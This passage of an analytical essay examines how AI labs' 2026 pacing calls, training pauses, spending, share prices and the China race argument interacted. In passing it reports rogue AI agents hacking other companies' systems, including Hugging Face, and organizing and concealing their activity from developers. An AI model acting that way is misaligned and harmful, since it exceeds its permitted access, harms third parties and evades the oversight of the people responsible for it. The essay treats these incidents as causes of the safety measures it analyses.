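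He proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so they could check its training as well as its finished models. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, to the extent that those agreements could be verified. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

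The order fits the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, in which companies find it harder to sustain pacing when they can hide their progress. Evaluators inside each company would make that progress harder to hide. But the second step needs government help because, as Amodei noted, some kinds of coordination would be legally difficult. Competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, even for a good reason.

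Amodei did not support the 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause. In 2026 he still thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. By then he also thought an extra year or two, if used well, could greatly reduce the risk. A safety researcher can therefore believe in an intelligence explosion and still spend years opposing a slowdown, which is roughly what Anthropic's leaders did.

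Leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with Amodei within 24 hours, according to Martin (*Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*). Altman accepted that more attention to safety would have a downside, Bloomberg reported (*OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development*, 2026). He also told Fortune that safety, not business pressure, had to determine how fast the company moved (*Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns*, 2026).

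Martin, a former Treasury official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the companies were in a prisoner's dilemma, in which none wanted to slow down without some assurance that the others wouldn't take advantage. A company in that situation risks little by agreeing in public, so what the companies did afterwards is better evidence than what they said.

### What the companies delayed

On 27 September, Yonhap's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (2026) reported that OpenAI had stopped training its latest models as reports of rogue agents mounted. The pause reportedly lasted 11 days. According to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, OpenAI confirmed in October that it had resumed reinforcement learning, with tighter security and no internet access for its most advanced models in training.

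Anthropic's longest delay was to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text and other data. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to safety projects.

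| Company and time | What it stopped or delayed | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks, and its largest runs for longer | The attack on Hugging Face; Astra's hacking ability |
| Anthropic, disclosed 2 September | Some advanced training | Attacks by rogue agents |
| OpenAI, September to October | Training of its latest models, reportedly for 11 days | Further reports of rogue agents |
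| Anthropic, November to January | Pretraining of its next model for at least six weeks | A higher safety standard, with no incident behind it |

Six weeks is a serious delay for a company whose closest rivals are only a few months behind. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up almost half of it. A commenter in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, argues that moving so many researchers was another real sacrifice. But six weeks is only 6% to 12% of the year or two that Amodei had hoped to gain.

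The delay also does not affect models that Anthropic had already trained. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by the middle of the month. Customers would have seen no sign of a slowdown. Any effect on releases should appear in 2027.

### Spending and rules

The four largest spenders, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, hardly changed their plans. In July they expected capital spending of $720 billion to $745 billion for 2026, and in October they expected $720 billion to $740 billion. The midpoint fell by $2.5 billion, or about 0.3%. The drop came from Microsoft, which would have spent more if suppliers had not been late in delivering data-centre capacity.

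This is fairly good evidence that the companies expected no fall in demand, but weaker evidence that the calls were insincere. Amodei proposed slowing improvements in capability, not shutting down data centres. Most of this equipment serves customers or takes years to build, and safety research also uses chips. A real slowdown would probably affect the timing and size of training runs long before it affected total spending.

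Governments had not set binding limits on the pace of AI development by the end of November. The White House had published an Accord on Super Intelligence, which Amodei says advocated steps similar to his evaluators. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* promised detailed proposals on pacing but put forward only the company's ideas for cybersecurity.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined what a law might contain. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to testing and audits, and accept evaluators on their premises. The law would also pace the frontier of AI and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. According to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026), regulators could block the training or release of models that passed certain capability thresholds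 without matching improvements in safety.

On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They now supported limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. But they also gave commercial and national reasons to continue, writing that competition drives progress and that countries have a growing stake in building the most capable systems.

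### The share fall of 14 September

On Monday, the first day of trading after Amodei's essay, the Nasdaq fell 0.56% and the S&P 500 fell 0.48%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026). These were ordinary daily changes, although CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* called them a slump.

Makers of chips and related equipment lost much more. The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026) reports falls of 3.3% for Nvidia, 4% for AMD and about 5% for Micron and Sandisk. In Asia, SK Hynix fell by more than 6%, Samsung by more than 4% and SoftBank by 10%, according to CNBC figures cited by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌* (2026).

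The Nasdaq's move leaves about 2.7 percentage points of Nvidia's fall unexplained if Nvidia normally moved in line with the index, and about 2.2 points if it normally moved twice as much.

Investors had other reasons to sell that day. A report the previous Friday had shown high inflation, oil prices were rising after Saudi Arabia shut a pipeline, and the interest rate on 30-year US government debt had reached 5.38%. Traders put the chance that the Federal Reserve would raise rates that Wednesday at 88%.

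However, these worries don't explain why shares in some of the biggest buyers of chips, including Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet, rose (Roytburg, 2026, *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*). Higher interest rates usually hurt both chipmakers and their customers, but a slowdown would reduce Nvidia's sales and could save its customers money. The difference in how the two groups' shares moved is therefore better evidence of the essay's effect than the fall in the whole market.

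SoftBank is a special case because it was one of OpenAI's largest investors, and Altman had just confirmed that OpenAI would not go public until 2027. Investors may have sold SoftBank shares because they would have to wait longer for their profits, whatever they thought about a slowdown. Altman linked the postponement to safety, but rising interest rates also made it a bad time to go public.

### Are the warnings a sales pitch?

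Some critics think companies warn about AI to make it sound powerful. The AI Now Institute, for example, argues that talk of extinction can serve as promotion. But shares in AI chip sellers fell after the September warnings. They should have risen if investors had heard the warnings mainly as good news about the product, so the fall counts against the idea that such warnings promote the whole industry.

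But the day's trading is weak evidence of whether the warnings helped Anthropic itself, because the public could not yet buy its shares. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to go public when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. It had reported two profitable quarters in a row and was telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion. A limit that applies to every company can benefit the one that is ahead. Karpf is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but he doesn't want companies to regulate themselves.

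Anthropic's share sale on 19 November raised $81 billion, the most any company has ever raised this way. The warnings evidently did not deter investors. It is harder to say whether they attracted any, because Anthropic was also profitable and growing fast.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, rejects the claim that these warnings are marketing. Several facts support his view. Yudkowsky and Bostrom were warning about superintelligence long before companies sold chatbots. Oil companies have not advertised their product by saying it could end civilization. Coxon gave up a job at a company that was about to go public and accused it of recklessness as he left, so he was probably not trying to promote it.

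The companies' behaviour also supports Alexander, though less strongly. A company that only wanted to sound responsible would have had little reason to move more than 100 engineers to safety work or to delay its next model. Amodei announced the delay 11 days after the share sale, too late to help sell those shares. He may still have hoped to impress regulators or future employees. In his second essay, he describes how Anthropic attracts staff through its reputation for responsible practices, and tells them to let its competitors know.

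Warnings can be sincere and also benefit the people who give them. A chief executive who believes that AI is dangerous, and that his own company is unusually careful, will want both stricter rules and more customers. Even if he is sincere, his warnings could still persuade someone else to invest in a competitor.

### The argument that slowing helps China

Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which implies there is little room to slow down. If the winner takes everything, any time spent on safety could decide who wins. Axios reports that American companies and policymakers feared China would take the lead if the United States slowed down alone, especially since free Chinese models were catching up.

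Amodei wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If every leading American company delayed by six weeks and China did not, the United States would lose roughly 12% to 23% of a lead of that size. It would lose less if Chinese developers learn from American models, because they would have less to copy during the delay.

If only Anthropic delays, the American lead hardly changes, because OpenAI and Google carry on. A company that delays alone takes most of the risk, including the risk of losing customers to other American companies. Opponents of any slowdown can therefore always cite a competitor, pointing to China if the slowdown is joint and to other American companies if one company slows down alone.

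Amodei treated China as a threat, writing in the second essay that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". This is close to the belief in decisive strategic advantage that critics blame for the race, and he used it to reject a full stop. He wanted tighter chip controls to protect the American lead, so that companies would have time to be careful. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the lead is large enough for reasonable precautions.

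Tighter controls may gain time, but they also make it harder to get China to agree to the plan's third step. Beijing's hostile response to the first essay was an early sign of that difficulty, although later that month the two governments set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

### Words and incidents

Safety researchers had been warning about these dangers for years. The 2023 open letter made much the same argument, and no major laboratory paused. In 2026, OpenAI stopped some training within weeks of its models breaking into other companies' systems. This suggests that the incidents led to the changes in 2026, though they may not explain all of them.

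A company with no interest in superintelligence might also have paused some training after the attack. What OpenAI's software did looked like a crime, and any company's lawyers would have wanted to know whether it could happen again. OpenAI's official reasons in August were practical ones about hacking. There is perhaps a 75% chance that it would have paused some training after the attack even if nobody had ever written about an intelligence explosion.

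But the researchers' ideas affected how people understood the attack. Without them, many people would probably have seen a badly designed test and a security failure. Amodei saw agents that shared a goal their developers had not intended, and asked what a more capable group would do. METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits concerned with dangerous AI, investigated the incident for the public. Martin says the incident alarmed people because the agents had organized themselves and concealed what they were doing, which safety researchers had long told people to look for.

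Anthropic's six-week delay is the clearest case of the ideas having an effect of their own. Amodei said no incident or credible suspicion of one had caused it. A purely commercial company might also have waited to protect its valuable model weights from theft, but it would have been less likely to delay to improve alignment. There is perhaps an 80% chance that Anthropic would not have delayed without its leaders' fear of losing control of self-improving AI.

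A simple Shapley calculation shows how credit for the delays might be divided between warnings and incidents. OpenAI's two pauses totaled nearly four weeks and Anthropic's delay was six, so together the two companies delayed some of their training by about ten weeks. Suppose that warnings alone would have produced no delay, as in 2023, and incidents alone three weeks. Warnings then add nothing if they come first and seven weeks if they come second, an average of 3.5 weeks. Incidents add three weeks if they come first and ten if they come second, an average of 6.5.

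The three-week figure is a judgement, and the total leaves out Anthropic's earlier pause because its length is unknown. The result also assumes that warnings have no effect without incidents. By 2026 AI was already doing much of the companies' research, so warnings alone might have had more effect than they did in 2023.

### How much the framing restrained and spurred

On these figures, the warnings caused about seven weeks of delay, nearly all of it at Anthropic. The companies also moved staff, paid for more monitoring and, in Anthropic's case, let in outside evaluators. These changes could matter more than the delay if they help researchers find a serious problem in time.

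The same ideas also gave people reasons to hurry. Pachocki wanted smarter models for defence, and Amodei wanted democracies to stay ahead. Amodei admits that Anthropic's strategy of setting a good example works best when the company is ahead, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz objects that a company can set an example from second place, and that Anthropic's pursuit of superintelligence encourages others to pursue it too.

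There is little evidence that the September warnings sped up the race. The four largest spenders did not raise their forecasts, and Anthropic's investors could cite profits and a huge expected market as reasons to invest. In this episode, the framing probably did slightly more to restrain the race than to spur it. That judgement covers only a few months and would change if the new limits on chips led China to speed up.

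Commerce limited how much the calls could slow or speed up AI development. Companies with impatient customers, newly public shares and rivals a few months behind could not wait for long without a rule that bound everyone. Martin notes that AI spending could reach 2.5% of American output in 2027, so a long pause would also hurt the wider economy. But the companies were already buying almost all the equipment suppliers could deliver, so even a very frightened executive could not have bought much more.
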